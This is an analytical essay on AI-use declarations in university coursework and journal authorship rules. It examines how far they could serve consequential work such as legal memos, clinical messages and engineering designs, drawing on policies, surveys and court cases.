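# Declaring AI use: what coursework and journal rules offer consequential work, and where the comparison fails

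## What an AI-use declaration is and where the practice comes from

An AI-use declaration is a statement by the person submitting a piece of work about whether, where and how an AI system helped to make it. Universities began asking students for these statements, and journals began asking authors, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Most declarations are short and appear on a cover sheet, in an acknowledgements section or in an appendix. The reader usually has only the writer's word that they are true. The same kind of statement could go on a court filing or a message to a patient, where readers may badly need to know how much of the work an AI did, but it is much less clear that a declaration can reliably tell them this.

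Edinburgh Napier University's *Assessment Declaration Cover Sheet* is a typical coursework version. The student enters a student number, a module title and a date, and declares that the assessment is their own work except where it acknowledges other sources, including AI tools. The student then ticks either "yes, I have used AI tools" or "no". A student who ticks "yes" has about 100 words to describe how, but the sheet has no field for the tool's name. The marker learns whether the student admits to using AI and roughly for what purpose, but not which sentences or ideas came from the tool.

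Journals tend to ask authors for slightly different facts. Universitas Pendidikan Indonesia's *AI Disclosure* rule for one of its journals requires authors to name the tool and its version, give the exact purpose (language editing, for example) and confirm that they take full responsibility for the content. Authors who used no AI must say so in a fixed sentence before the references. In its *Information Note to Authors on the Use of AI in Article Preparation*, another journal also asks for the manufacturer, the dates of use and the parts of the manuscript concerned. Readers of such a statement learn which tool was used, for what purpose and who is responsible for the content. Neither journal requires authors to estimate how much of the paper the tool produced.

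Some authors volunteer far more. Ansari (2026), in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*, a study of university AI policies, discloses that a language model extracted data from every source and proposed the initial coding. Generative tools also helped write first drafts of the research questions, one of the four propositions under test, a table, a worked example and several future scenarios. Ansari reviewed every code against its source and describes the analysis and conclusions as the author's own. The declaration is unusually informative, but it names no model and does not give the extent of assistance, meaning how much of an output comes from the AI by some stated measure. A reader cannot tell how much of each AI draft survived into the final text.

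### Honour pledges and statements of independent work

The student's declaration descends from the honour code. The College of William & Mary traces its code to 1779, but the closest early match for a modern cover sheet dates from 1842 at the University of Virginia. After repeated reports of cheating, the professor Henry St. George Tucker proposed that students attach a certificate to their examination answers, and the faculty agreed on 4 July. The Cavalier Daily (2008) reproduces the wording, in which each student certified having "derived no assistance during the time of this examination from any sources whatever". The existing rules against cheating stayed in force, according to Virginia Magazine's *The Evolution of Honor*.

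It was easy for the Virginia student to declare that they had received no help during one sitting. A student filling in an AI-use declaration often has to describe some help received over several weeks, much of it permitted.

The history of Princeton's honour code suggests that a signed pledge also needs a way to detect violations. Jarrett and Gordin (2026) explain in *Proctoring of In-Class Examinations* that students pledge on each examination that they have not violated the code, and must report suspected violations to a student-run Honor Committee. From 1893 the faculty relied on students to report one another and kept supervisors out of the room. By the spring of 2026, students could hardly notice a neighbour using an AI tool on a small device, and fear of exposure on social media had deterred many from reporting openly. This left the committee with anonymous tips that it struggled to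 follow up. Jarrett and Gordin base their case on a widespread perception of cheating and give no measured rate. The faculty nonetheless voted on 11 May, with one vote against, to put proctors in every in-class examination from July. Students were more divided. In a survey of 806 students, reported by Bonette (2026) in *After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams*, 50.1% favoured proctoring and 44.9% opposed it.

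Princeton students still sign the pledge and must still report violations. The faculty added proctors as extra witnesses because students could no longer see much of the cheating and were often reluctant to report it openly. A university that asks for an AI-use declaration on an essay has only the student's signature, because no classmate or proctor watches the student write at home.

For essays and theses, the AI-use declaration is closer to the signed statement of independent work than to the examination pledge. In a German example, Westsächsische Hochschule Zwickau's *Declaration of Authorship*, students declare that they prepared the work independently "in all its parts", used only the resources they list and bear full responsibility for the text. Some universities have added AI to the older wording. The physics department's version of the University of Zurich's *Declaration of Consent*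 has students state that they used no unauthorised aids, followed by the parenthesis "generative AI tools are also aids". Students accept the University of Dundee's *Academic integrity declaration* by submitting their work, without signing it. They agree both that the assignment is "entirely my own work" and that they have acknowledged any permitted use of AI. A student who used AI with permission and acknowledged it might reasonably wonder whether the first statement is still true.

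### Contribution statements in journals

Journals came to declarations differently, through disputes over whose names belonged on a paper. In the early 1980s John Darsee, a research fellow at Harvard, was found to have published nine papers based on fabricated data. At about the same time Robert Slutsky, a radiology resident in San Diego, was publishing a new article every ten days. A university committee reviewed 137 of his articles and found many invented experiments. Both men's papers carried the names of colleagues who had taken no part in the research. Editors call such people guest authors, and they use "ghost authors" for people who did the work but are not named.

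The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) responded in 1985 with its first statement on authorship. The current version, ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, has four criteria, and an author must meet all of them:

- a substantial contribution to the design of the work or to its data
- drafting the text or revising it critically
- approval of the final version
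- agreement to be accountable for every aspect of the work

Someone who meets fewer than four goes in the acknowledgements. ICMJE's examples include people who gave help with writing, language editing or proofreading.

These criteria determine who counts as an author, but readers still can't tell who did what. In *When Authorship Fails* (1997), Rennie, Yank and Emanuel argued that papers should specify what each participant contributed. Many journals adopted the idea in the form of contribution statements, which list the parts of the work each author did. At first most publishers collected these statements as free text, which made them hard to search or compare. A 2012 workshop hosted by the Wellcome Trust and Harvard led to a standard vocabulary, the Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT), according to *Origins of CRediT*, a history by the US National Information Standards Organization (NISO).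 CRediT has 14 roles and has been widely used since 2015. It became a formal American standard in 2022, according to NISO's *Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT)*. The roles listed in Science Editor's *CRT = Contributor Roles Taxonomy* include conceptualization, formal analysis, software and validation, with separate roles for writing the original draft and for reviewing and editing it.

CRediT describes the kind of work each author did better than the amount. Authors may add a degree of contribution to each role, but Dublin Core, a metadata organisation, lists only lead, equal and supporting as options. ICMJE acknowledges that contribution statements don't settle how much work, and of what quality, should earn authorship. So when AI arrived, the model journals already had was weak at recording how much work even people had done.

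It did have one safeguard that an AI-use declaration lacks, since a chatbot will not complain if the authors don't mention it. Every co-author approves the final version, and a co-author whose work someone else has claimed has good reason to object. ICMJE also advises editors to require written permission from everyone the authors acknowledge.

### Why journals barred AI systems from authorship

In January 2023 Stokel-Walker reported in *Nature* (*ChatGPT listed as author on research papers*) that several papers had listed the chatbot as an author. Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, objected that authorship carries accountability for the work, which nobody can effectively apply to a large language model. She said authors who used one should document it in the methods or acknowledgements. That month, *Nature* and the other Springer Nature journals added the ban on listing a model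 as an author and the requirement to document its use to their guide for authors. NISO's *Springer-Nature Sets Policy on Using ChatGPT* (2023) reprints the text.

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on research conduct, explained the reasoning in February 2023. It argued that an AI tool cannot take responsibility for a paper and, because it is not a legal entity, cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement (COPE, 2023). Human authors must therefore disclose which tool they used and how, and they remain liable for everything in the paper, including the parts the tool produced.

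*Science* banned AI-generated text and figures outright instead of requiring disclosure. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Academic Publishers Are Missing the Point on ChatGPT* (2023) contrasted this ban with a rule that allowed such material if authors described it in detail. ICMJE has chosen disclosure and issued expanded guidance in January (ICMJE, 2026). Authors now report AI writing help in the acknowledgements, where they would also credit a human language editor, and report AI used for data collection, analysis or figures in the methods. Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, failure to disclose may count as misconduct in some circumstances.

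In *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2024) accepts that an AI cannot be held accountable for a paper but doubts that accountability can be what separates authors from non-authors. He argues that in large medical collaborations, many credited authors understand only their own part, and sometimes no one can vouch for the whole. Language models, meanwhile, do tasks that would earn a human co-authorship in some fields, such as raising and rebutting objections. Levy sees three options. Journals could drop accountability as a criterion, which may oblige them to admit AIs as authors. They could enforce the ICMJE criteria strictly and strip authorship from a great many people. Or they could hold authors accountable only for their own contributions, which Levy considers the least disruptive option and which would still exclude AIs.

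Whichever of these is right, the 2023 exclusion was based on who can answer for the work, not on how much of it the AI did. An AI could do most of the intellectual work behind a paper and still be credited only in the acknowledgements.

### Declarations, process records and detection

Three sources of information about AI use are easily confused. A declaration is what a person says about the work, usually after finishing it. A process record is a log made during the work, such as a document's version history, saved prompts or an AI agent's action log. Detection is an inference from the finished text, usually by software that looks for signs of machine writing.

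Declarations, logs and AI detectors can each be wrong in different ways. A person making a declaration can lie, forget or misjudge what the AI did. An accurate log can still miss what happened in another program or on another device. A detector can flag prose that a person wrote unaided.

In practice, universities mix the first two. Hochschule Bremen's *AI Disclosure and Documentation* recommends that writers keep their own record of AI use, like a laboratory notebook, and warns that examiners may require the detailed history of prompts and responses. The University of Southampton's *Why and how to construct an AI declaration*, guidance for teaching staff from 2025, suggests an optional "prompt diary" covering every use of AI on an assignment. Such a diary is a process record only if the student keeps it while working, since one written up the night before the deadline is just a longer declaration.

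AI-detection software has lost favour with universities. The University of Cambridge's *Generative AI and Assessment* guidance tells staff not to rely on it, because it has not been proven accurate and provides no evidence to support an investigation. Ansari coded 55 policy documents, of which 23 took a position on detectors; 16 rejected them and one required them. In 17 of the 55, the main response to AI was to have people declare its use. These figures are rough indications, because the sample leans towards the United Kingdom and had a single human coder. They are consistent with Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026), which reviewed the misconduct procedures of all 140 UK universities and found that they increasingly rely on declarations, oral examinations and admissions by students.

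### How university rules differ

Universities that agree students should declare AI use still collect quite different information. Since 1 September 2026, the University of British Columbia has required every course syllabus to state how students may use generative AI in submitted work. Under the university's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Syllabus Language*, instructors set the disclosure requirements for their own courses and may ask students to keep records of their exchanges with AI tools. Two students on the same campus may therefore have to declare the same use differently, or one may not be allowed it at all.

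At Southampton the common core is larger. Students state whether they used generative AI and confirm that they followed university policy. Those who used AI also say which tool they used, how they used it and for which part of the assignment. Faculties add their own systems.

The humanities and social sciences template in the University of Cambridge's *Template declaration of the use of generative artificial intelligence* also covers the prompt and, in its last question, how the student used or changed the output. That question comes closer to recording the extent of assistance than anything on the Edinburgh Napier sheet, but the answer is free text, so two honest students could describe the same editing very differently.

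Rules also differ in what a reader can infer from a missing declaration. Where a course has adopted the template in the University of Copenhagen's *Declaration of using generative AI tools (for students)*, students must submit it even if they used no AI, so leaving it out breaks the rule. The University of Westminster's *For students* guidance requires students to declare only "meaningful" use, so a missing declaration could mean no use, use that the student thought trivial, or concealment.

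University staff occasionally write declarations too. The English edition of Hochschule Kaiserslautern's *Guideline Declaration of Originality for Examinations* (2024) is a machine translation from the German, and a footnote lists the software and language model used, with version numbers for both. It also names the person who checked and edited the translation, so a reader who finds a mistranslation knows whom to ask.

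### The appeal for consequential work

Work is consequential if its errors can harm people other than its maker. Examples include a lawyer's court filing, a consultant's report to a government department, a clinic's message telling a patient how to take a drug, the code running a payment system, and a study of whether a new AI model is safe to release. By contrast, an error in an undergraduate essay mostly affects the student's own marks.

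There is already some interest in extending the academic practice to other fields. Marc Watkins of the Mississippi AI Institute for Teachers, whom Kohli interviewed about university policies for *Disclosure or Disarray?*, wants AI use by public officials, health care providers and lawyers to be "open and scrutable by the public". The academic template is attractive to a manager in one of those fields because it is easy to adopt. Two boxes and 100 words are simple to add to a form and take a few minutes to fill in. Recent graduates will have signed something similar as students. The organisation need not buy software, store logs or change how anyone works.

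The form does little by itself. In the same article Chahna Gonsalves of King's College London, who has studied student declarations, says that there is "no real mechanism to verify disclosure" and that students have no compelling incentive to be truthful. A university can perhaps tolerate that on an essay. The risk is greater for a hospital that uses declarations to choose which messages a second clinician should check, because if a clinician wrongly declares that they didn't use AI, the message goes to the patient unchecked.

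## Deciding what the declaration is for

Anyone writing a rule has to decide what the declaration is for before deciding what to ask. A hospital that uses declarations to choose which messages need a second reader wants to know which passages an AI wrote. A tutor marking an essay wants to know how much of it is evidence of the student's own ability. Both could use the same form, with two boxes and room for 100 words, but the answers would not be equally useful to both.

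Researchers have not settled what AI declarations in their own articles are for. The World Conferences on Research Integrity are consulting on a shared standard for journals. *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, Seghers and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents to the first round debated whether declarations should mainly serve accountability, reproducibility, ethical transparency or all three.

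Teachers have other aims. In *Why Are We Asking Law Students to Disclose AI Use?*, the law librarian Stephanie Grace (2026) identifies one reason in each of four teaching policies. Yeshiva University wants to build a habit of candour. At Princeton, Charles Cameron gives extra credit to students who show how they used AI, so that he can teach the method to others. Mitchell Hamline School of Law wants to prepare students for the declarations that lawyers increasingly have to make to courts and clients. Larry Catá Backer, whose template makes students save every prompt and response, wants to make prohibited use harder to hide. Grace points out that such aims can conflict. A student will probably share fewer clever techniques on a form that could also be used as evidence of misconduct.

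### Five purposes and the facts each one needs

For consequential work, five purposes cover most of what an organisation might want from a declaration.

| Purpose | What the reader has to decide | Facts the declaration must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a person's ability | Whether to pass, hire or promote the person | What the person did without help |
| Deciding how closely to check | Which passages to verify, and how thoroughly | Which parts the AI made or changed, and who reviewed them |
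| Assigning responsibility | Who must answer for an error | The name of the person who signs |
| Tracing affected work after a model proves faulty | Which finished work to reopen | Model, version, date of use and location in the work |
| Measuring an organisation's dependence on AI | Whether the organisation could still do the work without it | Figures that are comparable from one year to the next |

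A declaration needs the fewest facts when its purpose is to assign responsibility. In the ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), a report on AI in American engineering firms, the author acknowledges AI help that included editorial drafting and accepts responsibility for all the conclusions and the final content. Readers learn who is accountable, but not which paragraphs the AI drafted.

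To check the work, a reader needs to know what people did after the AI had finished. *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026) offers sample wordings for the consultation's second round. The vaguest is a general assurance that the authors reviewed and edited everything. A more specific one states that a named author has compared every cited study with the original publication. An editor can act on the specific version because it shows which checks somebody has done and which remain. Some respondents think that much documentation is excessive, but *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* (2025), based on interviews with editors of health education journals, recommends enough detail for readers to judge how the authors evaluated the AI's influence.

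Tracing requires technical details that a marker would rarely want. Kari Weaver and Bert Seghers argue in the International Science Council's *Towards a reporting standard for AI disclosure* (2025), background reading for the same consultation, that declarations let readers identify the affected papers when somebody discovers a fault in a model. They also want a common format so that editors and research evaluators can compare articles, which is the closest academic practice comes to measuring dependence. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) suggest giving each AI research agent a tracking identifier, like the serial number on an electron microscope. Scientists could then check whether papers produced with a particular agent share a bias or error. They admit that updates keep changing the agent, so it is unclear when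 it stops being the same system.

An organisation with two purposes may need two declarations. *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence* proposes that authors describe all their AI use to the journal's editors but tell readers only about uses that could have influenced the science. A law firm could similarly give the supervising partner a full account and the client a shorter one.

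### A one-line declaration on a legal memo

Suppose a junior lawyer gives a partner a memo on whether a client should appeal, and the memo ends with the sentence "ChatGPT was used to improve the language." Versions of this sentence appear in almost every biomedical journal, according to the University of Turku's *"We used AI for editing" is not enough* (2026), and readers learn almost nothing from them.

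If the partner is deciding whether to promote the junior, the sentence is of some use, because it is a reason to give the junior less credit for the polished prose. But the partner can't tell how rough the draft was, or whether improving the language included reordering the argument. The memo is therefore still uncertain evidence of the junior's legal reasoning, which is probably what the partner most wants to judge.

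The sentence could do harm if the partner uses it to decide how closely to check. The partner may well assume that ChatGPT touched only the style, so the law needs no special attention. *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.*, a California Court of Appeal case from September 2025, shows why that is unsafe. The lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, told the Daily Journal (*State Court of Appeal issues 1st opinion sanctioning lawyer for AI hallucinations*) that he had drafted the appeal himself and then asked ChatGPT to "enhance the writing". He checked the format of the result but not the content. The law library blog WisBlawg (2025) reports that the court found 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated and imposed a $10,000 sanction. The opposing lawyers apparently noticed nothing until the court raised the matter.

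If Mostafavi's account is accurate, "ChatGPT was used to improve the language" would have been a truthful declaration on that brief. But a supervisor needed to know that the tool had rewritten passages containing quotations, and that nobody had checked the quotations against the cases afterwards.

The case also counts against the distinction between polishing text and writing new text, on which some journal rules depend. Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary* that the distinction still holds because the tool delivers what the user requests. Mostafavi says he requested polishing and received invented law. Hosseini and his co-authors do warn in a note that revision can introduce errors and that authors must check for them. Newer models may make this mistake less often, but the partner can't tell from the sentence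 which model the junior used.

That gap also makes errors harder to trace. ChatGPT has run on a long series of OpenAI models. If the firm learned that one of them altered quotations, it could search for every memo that mentions ChatGPT, but it would then have to reread them all in full, including those the faulty model wasn't used for.

The declaration also doesn't settle who is responsible, or even identify who used the tool. The junior's name on the memo identifies the user, with or without a declaration. Leiden Madtrics' *Why AI transparency is not enough* makes the general point that being open about AI use doesn't settle who is responsible.

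A memo carries the same declaration whether ChatGPT fixed three commas or rewrote every paragraph, so counting declarations doesn't show how much the lawyers depend on AI. If 60% of the firm's memos carried one last year and 60% carry one this year, the lawyers' reliance may have stayed the same or doubled.

*AI Disclosure Without Accountability* (2026), a preprint on journal practice, classifies an almost identical sentence as "symbolic" compliance. Its better example gives the model version, describes the prompts and includes some of them in a supplement. The junior could make the memo's declaration much more useful with less detail than that, by adding the model version, the date and "I then compared every quotation with the reported case". These additions would help the partner decide what to check and help the firm find the memo later, but they wouldn't show how good the junior's draft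 was.

### Evidence of a person, or work judged as a product

The comparison with coursework first fails because coursework has a different purpose. A tutor who sets a 500-word description of Albert Bandura's social learning theory, the sample assignment in Ansari's study of university policies, doesn't need the description itself. The tutor wants to find out what the student knows, and any help makes the answer weaker evidence of that. The effect can be large. Ansari cites a randomised trial of nearly 1,000 secondary-school mathematics students in Türkiye, in which unguided access to GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48%. In an exam without AI during the same session, those students scored about 17% lower than the control group, so their improved practice answers were worse evidence of what they could do alone.

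A bridge calculation is used to make sure the bridge can carry its traffic, and a correct load figure serves that purpose whether it came from a pencil, a spreadsheet or a language model. Help with the calculation matters only if it changes how likely an error is, or where to look for one. It may well reduce errors, for instance if a model flags a safety factor that the engineer left out. Similarly, a judge needs the cases cited in a court filing to exist and to support the argument.

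Copying the coursework form is risky. A tutor asks "did you have help?" partly to know how much to discount the work. A safety reviewer who reads the answer the same way might trust an unchecked calculation done without AI more than an AI-assisted one that three engineers have checked.

Professionals could reply that their signatures certify judgement too. North Carolina requires engineers to have "responsible charge" of the work they certify, which means they directly control it, know it fully and can answer questions about it, according to *Ethics Program* (NCDOT, 2026), a presentation hosted by the state's transport department. In a passage reproduced by TDCAA (2025), a Texas prosecutors' association, the *Noland* court said lawyers have a "fundamental duty" to read the authorities they cite. Few clients can redo an engineer's calculation, so they rely on the engineer. If the engineer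 let a model do the design and only skimmed the result, the client overestimates what the signature is worth, much as a marker overestimates a ghostwritten essay. On this argument, coursework and professional work differ only in degree.

This concern has merit, and the engineering profession takes it seriously. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an ethics case from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), describes an engineer who created design documents with AI drafting tools and reviewed the design "at a high level". The society's ethics board asks whether that was ethical and, separately, whether the engineer had to tell the client about the AI.

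But engineers have long signed designs that junior staff and software helped to produce, provided they directed and examined the work as it developed. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025), in *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*, holds them fully responsible "regardless of the degree of AI assistance" and tells them to keep calculations, drawings, and data inputs and outputs as proof that they were in charge. An engineer who directs and fully understands a design that a model drafted can satisfy the rule, but a student who fully understands an essay that a model wrote has still not shown that they could have written it.

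If an independent engineer recalculates the loads and gets the same answer, the client has good reason to trust the figure, however little the first engineer contributed. But a second reader who confirms that an essay is correct learns nothing more about who could have written it.

The reply therefore narrows the difference but does not remove it. Readers of professional work do depend on somebody's judgement, so they need to know what that person examined and understood, and how much AI helped is at most a clue to this.

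Some work belongs in both categories. A trainee's memo informs the client and also the firm's decision about the trainee. A journal article reports a finding and also advances its authors' careers. This may be why Resnik and colleagues defend declarations both as a way to assign credit fairly and as a way to help readers evaluate or reproduce the research. A declaration written for one reader can easily omit facts the other needs.

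### Whether student declarations have a point

Even in universities, some teachers doubt that declarations achieve anything. In *Four common arguments for acknowledging AI use (and why they are wrong)*, Salisbury and Zaphir (2025), learning designers at the University of Queensland, reject most of the usual case for them. They argue that declarations don't protect academic integrity, because a student can meet the requirement by acknowledging that AI generated the whole assignment, or by writing "I did not use AI" whether or not it is true. Declarations are also poor proof of responsible use, they argue, since a long appendix of prompts does little to show whether the student judged the output well. They also doubt that students learn to use AI by listing what they did with it. In their view, teachers have to teach the skill, set a standard for it and give feedback.

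Salisbury and Zaphir see some merit in a fourth argument, that declarations let teachers find out how students use AI, but they expect poor results. They predict that the best students will write pages about methods few others would copy, average students will admit to banal uses, and disengaged students may lie. They conclude that declarations are superfluous if students are principled, and otherwise give teachers "a reference sheet of lies".

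The second half of that dilemma is hard to answer wherever nobody checks. The first half is weaker, because a principled student still knows things that the marker doesn't. Similarly, when a scrupulous doctor has used AI to draft a message, a colleague still needs to know which paragraph to check. Salisbury and Zaphir have a strong case against using declarations to test honesty, but a weaker one against using them to help honest people pass on information.

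Grace argues that a bare declaration contains too little information to be useful. A student who writes that ChatGPT produced the first draft leaves out whether this was a good idea, how they verified the text and what they changed. The declaration also gives the student an excuse for mistakes, including ones the AI didn't cause. As AI spreads through everyday software, nearly everyone will be able to tick "yes", which will make the declaration even less informative. Where AI use is part of the lesson, Grace would have teachers set and mark a written reflection in which students explain why they gave the AI a task, what they rejected or corrected, and how they tested what they kept. Otherwise, Grace would have teachers give a valid reason for requiring a declaration or drop the requirement.

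Ansari would replace the question altogether. The study starts from a public post by Sylvia Terbeck of Liverpool John Moores University, who argued that asking students whether and how much they used AI yields little of value and encourages a culture of confession. In Ansari's nine-step alternative, teachers first decide what an assignment must show about the student and what evidence would show it. They consider the role of AI only at the seventh step. For the Bandura essay, one solution is to let students write with whatever tools they like and then question them briefly in person about their choices. Drafts and notes are weaker evidence, because a student can reconstruct them afterwards. The oral check takes staff time and can disadvantage students working in a second language. Ansari also acknowledges that the nine-step procedure is still untested.

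Ansari reaches a mixed verdict on declarations themselves. Students often fail to complete them and universities have no common standard for them, which supports Terbeck. Ansari counts their wide adoption in their favour, as a sign that institutions find them valuable, but this is weak evidence because a university might require declarations simply because they are easy to introduce.

Defenders of declarations argue first that they keep the record honest. Resnik and colleagues hold that readers are entitled to know how a piece of research came about and who, or what, did it. If someone later questions the work, investigators have a documented account to start from, which also protects the researcher's right to a fair process. Declarations also help assure the public that the research met proper standards. Resnik and colleagues answer the objection that nobody can enforce such rules by noting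 that nobody could ever reliably tell a clinical investigator's prose from a paid writer's, and this did not make ghost authorship acceptable. That reply concerns authorship rules, but it applies equally well to declarations.

This is a convincing argument that researchers ought to declare their use of AI. It doesn't show that readers can rely on those declarations, and a judge or hospital manager needs to be able to rely on them too.

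Even defenders of the duty to declare AI use accept that it has limits. Resnik and Hosseini (2025), in *Disclosing artificial intelligence use in scientific research and publication*, treat declarations as optional when AI merely edits existing text for grammar, spelling or organisation. Mohammad Hosseini had earlier supported mandatory declarations for writing help, but publicly changed his mind. With different co-authors, he now argues that a blanket sentence about readability no longer serves any of its original purposes, because AI's contribution is becoming too small to need credit, readers can't tell which passages it affected, and editors learn nothing about compliance when no journal bans such help. That reasoning suits a journal better than a court, where one altered quotation can mislead a judge.

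University guidance defends declarations on different grounds, which don't depend on anyone reading the form. The University of Southampton tells its teaching staff that declarations can set clear expectations and encourage reflective, responsible use. A student who knows from the start that they will have to explain their use of AI may think harder about whether to use it. Southampton's sample wording is less persuasive, because students can sign a statement that they used AI as critically as any other academic source without having been critical at all. Salisbury and Zaphir give a very similar tick-box, "I have used AI in an ethical manner", as an example of what plainly wouldn't work.

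The limited evidence on reflection suggests that timing may matter. In a study Grace describes, students in undergraduate chemistry and citizen science courses used a form to record their prompts, their purpose and their reasons for choosing AI. The researchers thought the form had potential as a teaching tool but did not test whether it led to sustained reflection. In a separate experiment, three short reflection questions made students less likely to accept incorrect advice from an AI. Those questions came during the task, while the students could still change their answers. A declaration completed at submission usually comes too late for that, but a court or law firm could require lawyers to state before filing which quotations they have compared with the original cases, while there is still time to check the rest.

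## Deciding what must be declared and on what form

Many researchers willing to declare their AI use don't know what to declare. In an Oxford University Press survey of more than 2,600 researchers worldwide, 74% were unclear which uses they should disclose (Heaton, 2026, *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence*). One respondent admitted to keeping AI use undetectable "as I'm not sure what to disclose". Only 36% recorded their use as they worked.

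Vague rules are partly to blame. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found rules at 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences, 29 of which borrowed closely from a learned society's policy. None of the four societies' policies in the review specifies which details a declaration must contain. The Association for Computing Machinery, whose policy 21 of the conferences use, offers a sample sentence in which ChatGPT helped to generate "text, tables, graphs, code, data, citations, etc." An author could attach that sentence to almost any paper. The societies wrote their policies in early 2023 and have each made only one to four minor changes since, although the tools can now do far more.

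### Any use, or only substantial use

Every rule has a threshold, the least AI use that people must declare, and the lowest possible is any use at all. Guidance from Universität Gießen advises students against using language models but requires those who do to declare it, for example in a footnote at the end of a paragraph. They must also name the software and give the prompt. If an AI helped with the outline, students must add a note there too. Under the guidance, a student who omits these notes and still signs the declaration of independent work has attempted to cheat.

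With a threshold this low, students don't have to decide whether their use was important enough to mention. The rule is also easier to enforce, because the examiner only has to show that the student used AI, not how much it mattered.

The strictest version comes from a German court. On 25 February 2026 the Administrative Court of Kassel ruled against two students whom the University of Kassel had failed and barred from resitting for using AI, one in a bachelor's thesis in computer science and the other in a master's term paper. According to *KI-Einsatz in Prüfungen*, a legal briefing for universities (Schlotfeldt and Brelle, 2026), the court held that it made no difference whether unauthorised help came from a person or a machine, and that students who create academic text with generative AI without marking it break the rules of good academic practice. The court also rejected a comparison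 with looking up sources on Google, because students who have an AI write a passage no longer evaluate the material themselves.

According to Acurio, which runs a citation-checking service, the court held that students cross the line "already with a single undeclared use of generative AI". Rhein-Zeitung's *Wer KI-Einsatz nicht offenlegt, riskiert Prüfungs-Aus* (2026) therefore advised students to follow disclosure rules closely.

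The ruling is less absolute than that line suggests. Both cases involved more than minor corrections. The court was convinced that AI had produced passages of text, and one of the students had struggled to understand the task before quickly producing an almost complete piece of work. The court also accepted that exceptions could apply where examination rules expressly allow AI. The master's student's case is closed, but the computer science student's appeal had reached Hesse's higher administrative court by June, as Schwarz (2026) reported in *KI in Prüfungen*.

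Universities are already citing the decisions. Guidance from Hochschule Stralsund (2026) refers to both and warns that using AI without prior authorisation may count as attempted deception, which is penalised with a fail. In December 2025 the Administrative Court of Hamburg took a similar line in a case about an eighth-grade pupil's reading diary, holding that pupils may use ChatGPT only if the teacher has expressly allowed it. According to *Regeln für Hochschulprüfungen* (Brandstädter, 2026), few German universities have clear rules on language models, so many students have to guess what their examiners would permit.

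In consequential work, an any-use rule puts a declaration on nearly every document once most staff use AI every day, so a clinic can't use declarations to decide which messages a second clinician should read first. German judges have also considered how much of a professional's work was AI-generated. In November 2025 the Regional Court of Darmstadt cut an expert witness's fee to zero after he failed to confirm, even when asked, that he had written his 14-page report himself. The report had substantive errors, including a wrong account of the accident, but according to Schlotfeldt and Brelle the decisive point was that AI had generated most of it. German experts must prepare their reports personally and tell the court who else was involved. The decision doesn't settle whether the expert would have lost his fee over a single AI-generated paragraph.

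A higher threshold keeps declarations rare enough for readers to notice them. Oxford University Press now expects its authors to be open about "any significant use" of AI. That wording lets the author, who has the most to lose from a declaration, decide whether one is necessary. Honest authors also find this hard to judge. Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026), in *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, discussed declarations with 11 academics while designing a form. A professor said it would "never cross my mind" to declare help with language, because the AI wasn't creating anything. Later in the conversation she remembered also asking it to invent titles for her papers.

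Writers can look up a task on a list, so a list leaves less to individual judgement than the word "significant", which people interpret differently. A leaflet from TU Chemnitz, for example, lists uses such as proofreading and separately lists prohibited ones, including having AI write whole sections alone. Someone has to decide which tasks to include in such a list.

### Letting researchers set the threshold

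Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer science researchers to rate whether authors should declare using AI for each of 21 tasks, on a scale from 1 (no need to declare) to 5 (always declare). The average was 2.95, close to "sometimes". Generating synthetic data scored highest, at 4.02. Proposing new hypotheses scored 3.54, translating a paper 3.31, and writing or editing code 2.96. On average, the researchers thought authors rarely need to declare using AI to make a paper more readable.

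The respondents also rated each task under two conditions of supervision. When the AI did most of the work and the author checked it loosely, ratings were about half a point higher than when the question didn't mention supervision. When the author did most of the work and checked the AI closely, ratings were slightly less than half a point lower.

From the ratings for the plain question, Mohapatra and Pruthi derive three tiers.

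| Tier | Average rating | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3.5 or more | Generating synthetic data, developing theoretical models, proposing hypotheses |
| Recommended | 2.5 to just under 3.5 | Thirteen tasks, including designing experiments, translating, cleaning data, writing code and drafting parts of the paper |
| Optional | Under 2.5 | Editing for readability, finding literature, formatting references, suggesting a structure, proposing a title or keywords |

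They also supply a template in which authors state which mandatory tasks they did with AI, which they did without it, and which don't apply to their paper. Authors then add any recommended tasks and, if they wish, optional ones. Finally, they describe how they reviewed the results, for instance that two authors tested the code, and take responsibility for the final content.

The request for specific checks is the template's best feature, because the next reader can see what remains to be done. But the template has no space for the name or version of the tool. Fewer than half of the respondents wanted declarations to name the model. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest this may be because a few commercial models with similar abilities dominate. A declaration without these details may be good enough for somebody judging a paper, but it doesn't help an organisation find all the work a faulty model was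 used for.

The tiers are a weak guide for other fields because they are based on opinions about what researchers ought to mention, not on how much harm a hidden error could do. The respondents were mostly early in their careers (70 of the 109 had three years' research experience or less), almost all worked in universities, and they disagreed widely. New hypotheses rank above translation and data cleaning, although Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that AI can introduce subtle errors in both of those tasks. A hospital that copied the tiers would not require staff to declare that an AI had translated a patient's dosage instructions.

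Mohapatra and Pruthi encourage other venues to repeat the survey and set their own tiers. A hospital or engineering firm would probably do better to rank tasks by how much damage an error could cause and how likely the next reader is to notice it.

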